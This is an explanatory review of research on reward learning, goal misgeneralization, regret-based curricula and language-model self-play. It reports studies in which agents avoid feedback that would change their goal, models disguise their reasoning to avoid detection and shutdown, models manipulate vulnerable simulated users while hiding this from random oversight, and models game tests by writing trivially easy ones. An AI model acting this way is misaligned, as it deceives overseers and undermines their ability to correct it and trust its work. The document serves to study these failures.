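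If the child knows how the parents disagree, it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. A child that maximises its reward asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her reduced that reward by 1, to 9. Asking the mother would then be worse than asking the father by either goal. The child would get 9 instead of 10 if the goal is to be a banker, and 0 instead of 1 if it is to be a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind, while any riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

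An agent can still gain by influencing an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, it can take an action that swaps the two rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

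### An agent that avoids the question

Armstrong and colleagues propose making an agent's goal depend on what would have happened without its influence. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour's time can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that *would have been* in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by doing so.

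They compared this counterfactual agent with a standard one, training both by Q-learning on a four-by-three grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lay one step north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lay one step south. The father was one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1, and an agent that had asked neither parent gave both goals equal weight. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her, and the researchers treated her answer as correct.

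When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent asked neither of them and took the money. This earned 4.9 under its own half-and-half weighting but −0.1 under the correct goal. The counterfactual agent went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. The standard agent avoided its parents, without being programmed to, because their answer would have replaced its mixed goal with one that gave less reward.

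When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the standard agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money, and earned 9.5. It needed her actual answer to set its goal, even though that answer was certain in advance. The counterfactual agent skipped the trip and earned 9.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 5.2, but its true average was 2.45. The counterfactual agent asked the mother and averaged 5.0. When the parents always agreed, the two agents behaved alike and earned 5.2.

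The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers graded both agents by the mother's answer but built that standard into only the counterfactual one. In practice, designers would have to decide which hypothetical answer counts, define "asking" and "parent", and give the agent a way to estimate what the answer would have been. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". This complicates oversight because people often want to correct a system during use.

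*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses that difficulty by first letting an agent refuse updates to its goal without penalty, so that it has no reason to block them in more harmful ways. It then gives the agent a new goal, which is to take the actions that would be best under the old goal if the agent accepted the updates. In an experiment with language models, changing the prompt along these lines greatly reduced how often models disguised their written reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown.

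Letting a learner choose its teacher can also help. In *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), a learner that chose which teacher to consult earned more reward than one assigned a teacher at random, because it could ask more informative questions. The teachers gave information about fixed values, like parents who agree on the right career but differ in how clearly they explain it. Choosing between them affected how much the learner found out about those values without changing them.

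*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that agents keep updating their reward functions during use, partly by asking designers about outcomes the agents are unsure of. Designers would then not have to specify everything in advance. Which of these cases applies matters here, because if an agent's questions can change the designers' answers, the agent is in the position that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

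People's preferences change, sometimes because of the AI systems they use, so there may be no fixed preferences for a system to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment that could apply in this case and finds that each either tends to cause unwanted influence or is too averse to risk.

### Evidence from language models

Both 2020 papers used tiny, purpose-built settings. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, and the career grid had twelve squares. There is no known rerun of either paper's tests from 2025 or 2026, but several newer experiments are relevant to parts of the idea.

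Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) come closest in *MONA*. They trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve programming problems in two steps. Gemini first wrote test cases, which a language model scored for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote a program and was rewarded based on how many of its own tests the program passed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the reward from the second. The model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then to write programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back.

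Their alternative, MONA, trained the test-writing step only on the score for the tests. The model earned a lower total reward in training but wrote programs that did better on the researchers' tests. This held across ten runs of each method, and both methods had access to the same scores. Models trained with either method sometimes wrote easy tests, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, ordinary training revealed the incentive to write easy tests and MONA hid it. Their results also suggest that developers could lose that protection if they trained several models with MONA and kept the one with the highest total reward, because this selection would add an outer loop that again favours easy tests.

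MONA does not stop cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that checks for the known test cases and returns the expected answers. It may also prevent a model from learning good long-term strategies that its overseers don't understand. The researchers also prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and this may have affected what the model learned.

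A learner can also influence the people who provide its feedback. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An overseer who sampled conversations at random would find little wrong. The models changed the feedback they learned from, even though they didn't choose their users.

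Training a model on its own outputs isn't enough to strengthen an unwanted tendency. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as flattery or hostility to humanity, then repeatedly trained new copies on their predecessors' text. The traits mostly persisted or faded. In one group of 270 trials, where the models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew stronger in only 12.

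The traits did grow reliably when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its latest answers to the original model's. When each round started again from the original model, this growth mostly disappeared. The effect therefore seems to require both a preference for the model's own tendencies and training that accumulates over rounds.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, show that researchers can convert older toy safety tests into text and run them on language models, though their own set of tests differed. When they trained models on these tasks, the models' reward rose, but a hidden score for the intended behaviour did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' early competence, which led them to quickly find a strategy with high local reward and settle on it before discovering the safer one. Prompting the models to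 explore did not fix this.

The tree-chopping agent at first lacked the skill to reach the situation that exposed its wrong goal, and these models settled too quickly. Both can happen without an incentive to influence future data, so showing that such an incentive is at work takes a comparison like the one in *MONA*, which changed whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps and kept the rest of the supervision the same.

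Some current methods deliberately reward a model for influencing its training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model writes its own training data, an inner loop trains the model on that data, and an outer loop rewards the model if its performance on a target task improves. The same two-loop structure caused failures in Krueger and colleagues' tests, but here the designers want the model to respond to the incentive. Whether that is safe depends largely on whether the model can also make the target task easier.

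*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) goes further by having a model write programs that change its own weights, the numbers that training normally adjusts. Changes are kept or discarded based on a fixed test that the model can't see. The edited model also did better on a separate set of problems that played no part in choosing the changes. Hiding the test makes it harder for the model to raise its score by choosing easier questions. But edits that leave a wrong goal in place would still pass if none of the test's tasks distinguish that goal from the right one.

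## Do automatic curricula include the tasks that expose a wrong goal?

Many training pipelines use an *automatic curriculum*, software that keeps choosing what a learner will practise next. In one version, *unsupervised environment design*, a teacher program proposes tasks, or *levels*, and a student trains on them. The teacher typically generates a batch of random levels, has the student try each one, scores the levels and stores those with the highest scores. The student then trains on the stored levels, and the teacher updates their scores as the student improves. The teacher's scoring method largely determines how many mazes with moved cheese the mouse gets.

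The simplest teacher gives every level the same score, which amounts to random sampling and is called *domain randomization*. Distinguishing tasks then appear at their base rate.

Another common score is *learnability*. If the student succeeds at a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is $p(1-p)$. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) explains $p$ as the chance of getting a success to learn from and $1-p$ as the room left for improvement. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the student succeeds half the time.

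The third score is *regret*, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the score the student gets. With $V(\pi,\theta)$ again standing for the expected score of behaviour $\pi$ in level $\theta$ by the intended goal, regret is

$$G(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)-V(\pi,\theta).$$

If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, regret is $1-p$ in a solvable level and 0 in an unsolvable one. For a mouse that always goes to the corner, the scores are as follows.

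| Maze | Success rate | Random sampling | Learnability | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, easy route | 1 | Same for all | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese in the corner, hard route | 0.5 | Same for all | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cheese elsewhere, within reach | 0 | Same for all | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | Same for all | 0 | 0 |

### Why a good average can hide a wrong goal

In terms of regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a level as distinguishing by a margin $C$ if at least one behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal has a regret above $C$. The definition requires only one because several behaviours can tie for optimal. If walls cut the mouse off from the corner, every behaviour is equally good by the corner goal, whether or not it gets the cheese. The maze still counts as distinguishing, even though a corner-seeking mouse might happen to find the cheese.

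Their first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises the average score, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing by a margin $C$, the rest are non-distinguishing, and the distinguishing share rises to $\beta$ when the system is in use. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so the theorem allows it to stop at any policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal optimally and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best average score in use.

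To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues construct the policy. In each distinguishing level, it follows a behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal and has a regret above $C$. In every other level, it follows any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing ones, so

$$\text{shortfall in training}\le\alpha,\qquad \text{shortfall in use}>\beta C.$$

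Suppose the best possible score in every maze is 1, and the corner-seeking mouse scores 0 when the cheese has been moved out of the corner and 1 otherwise. If the cheese has been moved in 1% of the training mazes, the mouse averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can produce this mouse. If the cheese has been moved in 90% of the mazes it meets after training, it averages 0.1, which is 0.9 below the best.

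The theorem doesn't show that training will produce the policy that seeks the corner. Other policies with equally good averages may go to the cheese, and which policy a system learns depends on which is easier for it to learn.

### Why minimising the largest regret rules it out

Now suppose the teacher always picks the mix of levels $\Lambda$ on which the student's expected regret is highest, and the student tries to make that regret as small as possible. This objective is *minimax expected regret*:

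$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi,\Lambda).$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average return in use is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels. The student sees the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of mazes, including the one in use.

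The corner-seeking mouse falls far short of this standard. The teacher would give it only mazes with moved cheese, where its regret is 1, even though just 1% of the original mazes were like this. Conversely, a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best average under every possible mix must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret solution.

The guarantee is weaker when the student can't see everything relevant. Suppose some mazes hide the cheese in one of two identical boxes, chosen at random with equal probability, and the mouse has time to open only one. Its expected regret in those mazes is at least 0.5, however well it behaves. Minimising the largest regret then gives it no incentive to reduce its regret in other mazes below 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a known refinement of minimax regret could fix this.

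Choosing the levels where the student scores lowest does not work, because it favors levels that are impossible to solve. The researchers tried this in the corner maze. With most training mixes, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes. The agents trained this way did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

### Three worlds with a mouse

The theorem assumes a teacher that can find the levels with the highest regret. To test how well real teachers do this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds on a 13-by-13 grid and gave a reward only for the intended goal in each.

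In *Cheese in the Corner*, distinguishing levels have the cheese in a random position. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese usually sits on a dish, but the two are apart in distinguishing levels. Reaching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish in these levels gets no cheese. In *Keys and Chests*, opening a chest uses up a key and earns the mouse a reward. Most training levels have three keys and ten chests, so it makes sense to pick up every key. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so a mouse that collects every key wastes time.

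The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried none and all. They compared random sampling with two regret-based teachers:

- *Robust prioritized level replay* (PLR) stores the random levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the student only on those.
- *ACCEL* does the same but also makes small edits to stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the edited copies that have high regret.

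In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could make more distinguishing levels from those it already had, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Each teacher used one of two estimates of regret. The first was exact, because a program calculated the best possible score for each level. The second subtracted the student's current average score on a level from its highest score so far on that level. Only the second would be available in most practical settings.

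With random sampling, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the total in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The agents that pursued the wrong goal were still competent, since they did well on ordinary levels and scored highly by the proxy goal on distinguishing ones. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of levels was enough, so no single share seems to be safe in every environment.

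The regret-based teachers usually raised the share of distinguishing levels well above the base rate. In Cheese in the Corner, both prevented the error at a base rate of 1%, with either regret estimate. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, worked in all three worlds at every nonzero base rate tested.

Longer training with random sampling helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, the mouse gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the standard 200 million steps. When the share of distinguishing levels was lower, even 1.5 billion steps of random sampling did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

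The threshold in the dish world also depended on how prominent the dish was. In the main experiments, the mouse's view of the maze encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the researchers encoded the dish only once, even random sampling was fairly robust at small shares of distinguishing levels. Encoding the dish more times made random sampling much more prone to the error, but had little effect on how far the regret-based teachers raised that share.

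The researchers tested one agent from each training setup on 122 versions of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents that did well on average across distinguishing levels still failed to get the cheese when it was in certain positions.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it estimated regret from the highest score so far. Chests are rare in the distinguishing levels, so the student seldom gets a high score there by chance. The highest score so far is then lower than the best possible score, which makes the regret estimate too low. ACCEL seems to have made this worse by copying levels that the estimate wrongly favoured. PLR, which doesn't copy levels, was less affected.

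Rutherford and colleagues found a more general problem with regret estimates. They sorted 2,500 levels from a simulated robot-navigation world by how often the student succeeded, and calculated two standard regret estimates for each. One compares the highest score so far with the student's prediction of its score. The other measures how much better the rest of an attempt went than the student predicted at each step, counts any shortfall as zero, and averages over the steps. The first had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with success rate. The second correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it also favoured levels the student had already mastered. A curriculum based on either estimate would spend much of its time on tasks the student can already do.

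This is consistent with the good results in the cheese worlds. The robot sees its surroundings only through distance readings, and Rutherford and colleagues suspect that it therefore predicts its scores badly. The mouse sees the whole maze, and its estimate uses actual average scores instead of predictions.

Exact regret worked well for the robot too. When the researchers scored levels by $1-p$ and used only solvable levels, the resulting agent was about as robust as one trained on learnability. When they also allowed unsolvable levels, the same score did badly because it favoured them.

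In the cheese world, the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart. About 18% of its ordinary mazes are unsolvable, as are about 7% of those with the cheese placed at random. Suppose 1% of all mazes have randomly placed cheese, and a corner-seeking mouse has mastered every solvable ordinary maze. Only about one in twenty of the mazes it always fails would then be solvable, so a teacher that trained it on everything it fails would mostly give it unsolvable mazes.

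### How learnability can skip distinguishing tasks

This argument is reasoned from the definitions, and no known experiment has tested it. A mouse that always goes to the corner never gets cheese placed elsewhere, so $p=0$ and mazes with the cheese elsewhere have zero learnability, even though their regret is as high as possible. A teacher that ranks mazes by learnability will therefore pass over the mazes that would correct the mouse.

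Most students act with some randomness, so $p$ may be slightly above zero. If the mouse reaches the moved cheese by chance 2% of the time, the maze has a learnability of 0.0196, the same as a maze that the mouse solves 98% of the time. The regret is 0.98 for the first maze and 0.02 for the second. The teacher also has to estimate $p$ from a few attempts. With ten attempts per maze, the mouse would fail all ten about 82% of the time, and the teacher would then estimate the maze's learnability as zero.

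This effect could be weaker early and late in training. Early on, before the mouse prefers the corner, it may find the cheese equally often in both kinds of maze, so ranking by learnability would not favor either kind. Late in training, if the mouse solves every ordinary maze 99% of the time, each has a learnability of 0.0099. A moved-cheese maze that it solves 2% of the time has a learnability of 0.0196, so it would rank above them. The curriculum is most likely to leave out tasks that the student fails every time after it has settled on the proxy goal.

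By default, Rutherford and colleagues' method takes only half of each training batch from levels with high learnability and chooses the rest at random. If the high-learnability half contains no distinguishing levels, the exposure rate is half the base rate. With 1% distinguishing mazes, that would be 0.5%, even further below the roughly 10% that random sampling needed in Cheese in the Corner.

The formula applies only when each attempt either succeeds or fails. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the scores. This could also miss a wrong goal, because if a mouse always collects too many keys and gets the same mediocre score, the variance is zero. Learnability also does not favour a task for being unusual. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey of training methods, points out that it does not measure novelty.

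Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization. They thought it might help to the extent that it leads to training on distinguishing levels. Repeating the cheese experiments with a learnability-based teacher could settle whether it helps.

### Work from 2026

There is no known rerun of this kind from 2026, but *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) tests several curricula on a similar selection problem. Its random mazes contain a key and a locked door. In most of them the agent can ignore both and walk to the goal, but in a small fraction the door blocks the way and the agent has to fetch the key first.

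Learnability did poorly in these mazes, as did PLR with either of the standard regret estimates. The researchers' own estimate did better. It measures how far an attempt ends up below the best position the agent reached along the way, according to the agent's own predictions. To avoid impossible mazes, it gives zero to any maze the agent has never solved, so it can't pick out a maze where a wrong goal leads to failure every time. Once the agent has solved a maze, the estimate can stay high even if successes are rare, which gives it an advantage over learnability. The experiment tested whether agents learned a skill, not which goal they pursued, so it supports only part of the argument about learnability.

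Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, brought regret-based selection to language models that solve generated puzzles. The model tries each puzzle $n$ times. If it succeeds $s$ times, the regret is

$$\rho=\mathbf{1}[s\ge1]-\frac{s}{n},$$

where the first term is 1 if at least one attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. On one dice task, the method reached 71.8 after long training, while the baselines levelled off at 33.3.

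This formula also gives zero regret to a puzzle that the model always fails, because it treats the puzzle as impossible. But a rare success counts for much more than it does in learnability. With a 1% success rate and 16 attempts, the expected value of $\rho$ is about 0.14, while $p(1-p)$ is about 0.01. The method also replaces some of the chosen difficulty levels with random ones and gradually raises the priority of levels it hasn't used recently. Both features would give a neglected level another chance of being selected.

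Other recent curricula focus on tasks of medium difficulty. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects tasks by learnability. *Learning from Failures* (2026) replays questions with moderate success rates and samples from the full set only when it runs short of them. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) trained a small model to predict $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for each question before the main model tries it. Their method needed up to 78% fewer training steps to match ordinary training.

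Skipping hopeless questions saves so much time because of how these models learn. A common training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model answer a question $m$ times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same score, nothing changes. With scores of only 0 and 1, Mahrooghi and colleagues give the chance of this as

$$p^m+(1-p)^m.$$

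With 16 answers, the chance that all of them fail is about 85% at a success rate of 1% and 100% at a success rate of zero. Even a teacher that measured regret exactly could not use GRPO to correct a wrong goal on tasks that the model always fails. The mouse experiments used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which compares each result with a learned prediction. A mouse that expected cheese and found none could therefore learn from the failure, at least until its predictions adjusted.

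Outside help can make such tasks useful again. The method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a model targeted guidance from a teacher on a few problems it has always failed. Once some of its attempts succeed, ordinary training can reinforce them. In the mouse example, a teacher could lead the mouse to the moved cheese a few times. The teacher must know the right answer, and the tasks it helps with must include those that would expose a wrong goal.

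Curricula also differ in what an overseer can learn from them. In Rutherford and colleagues' method, the student attempts each level before it is scored, so an overseer could record the levels that the student always fails and check whether any were solvable. In *Goldilocks RL*, the small model chooses questions before they are attempted, so there are no answers to inspect for the questions it rejects.

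Brown and Young investigated whether an agent's training pipeline is enough to predict the goal it will pursue. They trained agents with over 100 different pipelines and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Reliable predictions would help designers choose which tasks to add to distinguish the intended goal from wrong ones, instead of relying on an automatic curriculum to include them.

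### What the regret guarantee depends on

The teacher must be able to produce distinguishing tasks. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues left distinguishing levels out of the training supply, ACCEL with its usual edits had none to multiply. When they let the edits move the cheese anywhere or swap the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented the wrong goal even without distinguishing levels in the supply. The designers did not need to know which levels were distinguishing, but they had to build a generator that could vary the right feature. Varying the position of a piece of cheese is much easier than varying, for example, whether a language model's user is vulnerable.

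The guarantee also requires a correct reward on those tasks, because the teacher calculates regret from the reward it has. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the mouse reward for reaching the corner. The corner-seeker then has zero measured regret in mazes with moved cheese, so a regret-based teacher treats those mazes as mastered and stops choosing them. Random sampling would keep them at their base rate, so an overseer might notice the uneaten cheese.

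A reward that is wrong only in rare mazes could do more damage. Suppose the mouse correctly goes to the cheese, but in 1% of mazes it is rewarded for reaching the corner instead. It scores zero in those mazes, so its measured regret there is high. The teacher will give it many more of them, and it may learn to go to the corner. A regret-based curriculum could therefore make an error in 1% of the tasks a large part of the training. This too is inferred from the definition of regret, not shown by an experiment.

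Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, study a related approach for a fixed environment. They assume that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation to the written reward, measured on the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of these functions. In five environments, the agent's worst-case reward was higher than an earlier method's.

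The worst-case reward can be arbitrarily bad in situations that the reference policy never visits, so this training penalises the agent for departing from familiar behaviour. A regret-based curriculum instead selects tasks where familiar behaviour fails. Combining the two would require a way to decide which unfamiliar tasks have a trustworthy reward.

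## What goes wrong when a language model writes its own training problems?

The curricula described so far choose from tasks that designers supplied or from a generator they built. A language model can also write the tasks itself. In *proposer-solver self-play*, a *proposer* writes problems and a *solver* answers them, and one model often plays both roles. Nothing outside the system then fixes the base rate. If the proposer stops writing problems that would reveal a wrong goal, the exposure rate falls to zero even if no rule skips a task.

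Researchers have trained agents to set tasks for other agents since at least 2017, but many recent language-model systems follow the design that Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Absolute Zero*. One round of it goes as follows:

1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a short Python program with an input, under instructions to make it different from them.
2. Python runs the program. The problem is valid if the program finishes without an error, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice.
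3. The solver sees part of the problem and has to supply the rest. For example, it predicts the output, or finds an input that would produce a given output.
4. Python checks the solver's answers, and the solver earns a reward for each correct one.
5. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles, and the next round begins.

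If the solver's success rate on a problem is $\bar r$, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This matches the regret estimate that Faro and colleagues used for puzzles, so it also gives zero for a problem the solver always fails.

The method teaches skills well. Zhao and colleagues started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. Self-play raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. Its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although the self-play used only coding problems.

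### Seven versions of the loop

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of this loop keep it stable. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to predict the output of Python programs it had written, and varied three things.

One was the filter, which let a program into the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. When the filter was off, anything in a readable format entered.

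Another was the solver's reward. Under a *correctness* reward, an answer was rewarded if it matched Python's output. Under an *agreement* reward, the solver answered each problem 16 times, and each answer's reward was the fraction of the 16 answers that matched it.

Finally, they varied the answer key used to compute the proposer's reward. The key was either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed, and the reward was higher when the solver's answers disagreed with the key more often.

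The researchers ran seven of the eight combinations, then repeated them in a tiny made-up language with 15 operators, in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number.

| Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True outputs | Correctness | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True outputs | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
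| Its own claims | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True outputs | Correctness | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claims | Correctness | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claims | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter on, the model learned under every reward tested. The solver's accuracy in Python reached 0.67 even in two runs where its reward never used a correct answer. Without the filter, accuracy in Python fell below 0.01 under every reward.

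The unfiltered runs failed in two ways, depending on how the solver was rewarded. When it was rewarded for correctness, the pool filled with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or how decimals are displayed, and the reward stopped being informative. The tiny language can't express such programs, and the correctness-rewarded runs in that language stayed near their starting accuracy. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, accuracy fell in both languages.

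### Agreement in place of correctness

Suppose the solver gives 16 answers to a problem, 12 of them "7" and four "8", and the correct answer is 8. Under the agreement reward, each wrong answer gets a reward of 0.75 and each right one gets 0.25, so training pushes the solver further towards 7. The average reward is 0.625, but the accuracy is 0.25.

Pu and colleagues track the difference between these two numbers, which is the gap between self-agreement and correctness. If a share $p_k$ of the answers give the value $k$, and a share $p_{\text{correct}}$ are right, the gap is

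$$\sum_k p_k^2-p_{\text{correct}}.$$

This measure is 0 when every answer is the same and right, and 1 when every answer is the same and wrong. It came close to 1 within about 200 steps in both unfiltered agreement runs in Python. All 16 answers then earn the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce and the error persists.

The solver had come to pursue the wrong goal of agreeing with itself, in the behavioural sense of "goal" used for the mouse. Its reward rose towards the maximum while its accuracy fell almost to zero, so someone watching only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

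The mouse kept its wrong goal because it rarely met a maze where the cheese had been moved. The solver, by contrast, could attempt any number of problems where its agreed answer was wrong and still learn nothing from them, because its reward was computed without checking that answer against anything outside the model. Many of the unfiltered problems could not have revealed the error even with such a check. For example, if a program prints the result of a coin flip, a solver that always answers "heads" does as well as any solver could, so the problem is non-distinguishing by the definition given earlier.

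It is less clear why the filter was enough to make the agreement reward work. Such a reward strengthens whatever answer the solver already gives most often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under majority voting, the model converges on its most likely answer whether or not that answer is right. Presumably the most likely answer is right often enough on programs with a reproducible output. Pu and colleagues add that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, so these receive more reward than sound ones.

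Training on more problems can make matters worse. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), training on self-generated rewards was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Ding (2026) starts from this result in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. Both papers study fixed sets of problems, but the reward is the same kind used when models write their own problems.

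In Ding's simplest model, each problem has two possible answers and the solver votes three times. If it gives one of the answers with probability $p$, the average push towards that answer is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. On its own, each problem would just settle on its initial favourite. But the problems share parameters, and a parameter that moves all answers the same way, such as a general preference for one value, collects the push from every problem at once. With $N$ problems, the parameters specific to one problem get only $1/N$ of the training. More problems therefore settle more slowly, which gives the shared preference more time to take over. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem and earns a perfect reward for it.

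The collapse disappeared when Ding removed the shared direction from a small test network, and it returned when Ding restored that direction. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that whether majority votes can replace real checking depends on whether the errors in the votes share a component across a batch of problems.

### Why an answer key sped up the collapse

In the unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since one would expect access to correct answers to make a proposer safer.

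Their explanation is that the answer key improves the problems but isn't used to score the solver. A proposer scored against true outputs concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver's answers converge more easily, so the solver reaches a false consensus sooner. The reward formula suggests a further reason. This proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's answers are wrong, so it has an incentive to keep writing problems the solver gets wrong, while the solver is rewarded for giving consistent wrong answers.

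This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The finding comes from comparing two runs that both ended near zero. In the tiny language, the run with the answer key ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. Clean programs also can't be the whole cause, because the filtered run with the same rewards trained on clean programs too and did well.

### How much leakage the filter can tolerate

Pu and colleagues next made the filter leak. At a leak rate of 5%, each program that fails the check still has a 5% chance of entering the pool. They tested seven leak rates in the version where neither role had access to true outputs.

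The training measures worsened at lower leak rates than test accuracy did. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between self-agreement and correctness rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

A broader test average, which included easier problems and other kinds of task, hid this until the leak rate was higher. With no leak, training raised the average from 0.313 to 0.619. At a leak rate of 40% it reached only 0.329, so nearly all the benefit of training was gone, but a person who compared the model only with its earlier self would have seen a small improvement. The average fell below its starting value only at a leak rate of 70%.

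These thresholds are rough. In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let it leak at 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a filter that stayed strict. The same leak from the beginning had done almost no harm, which suggests results vary a lot between runs.

The strict filter also created a problem late in training, when fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the pool and learning stalled. Loosening the filter did not help, because most of the rejected problems were the wrong difficulty for the solver.

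### Valid problems that are all alike

A filter that checks problems one at a time can't detect that they have become too similar. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a proposer wrote theorems meant to help a solver prove 3,323 target theorems. The proof-checking language Lean checked every proof, so invalid proofs earned no reward. But over a long run, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems came to have conclusions of the form "A or B", and many were long and convoluted. Practising on them did not help the solver with the targets.

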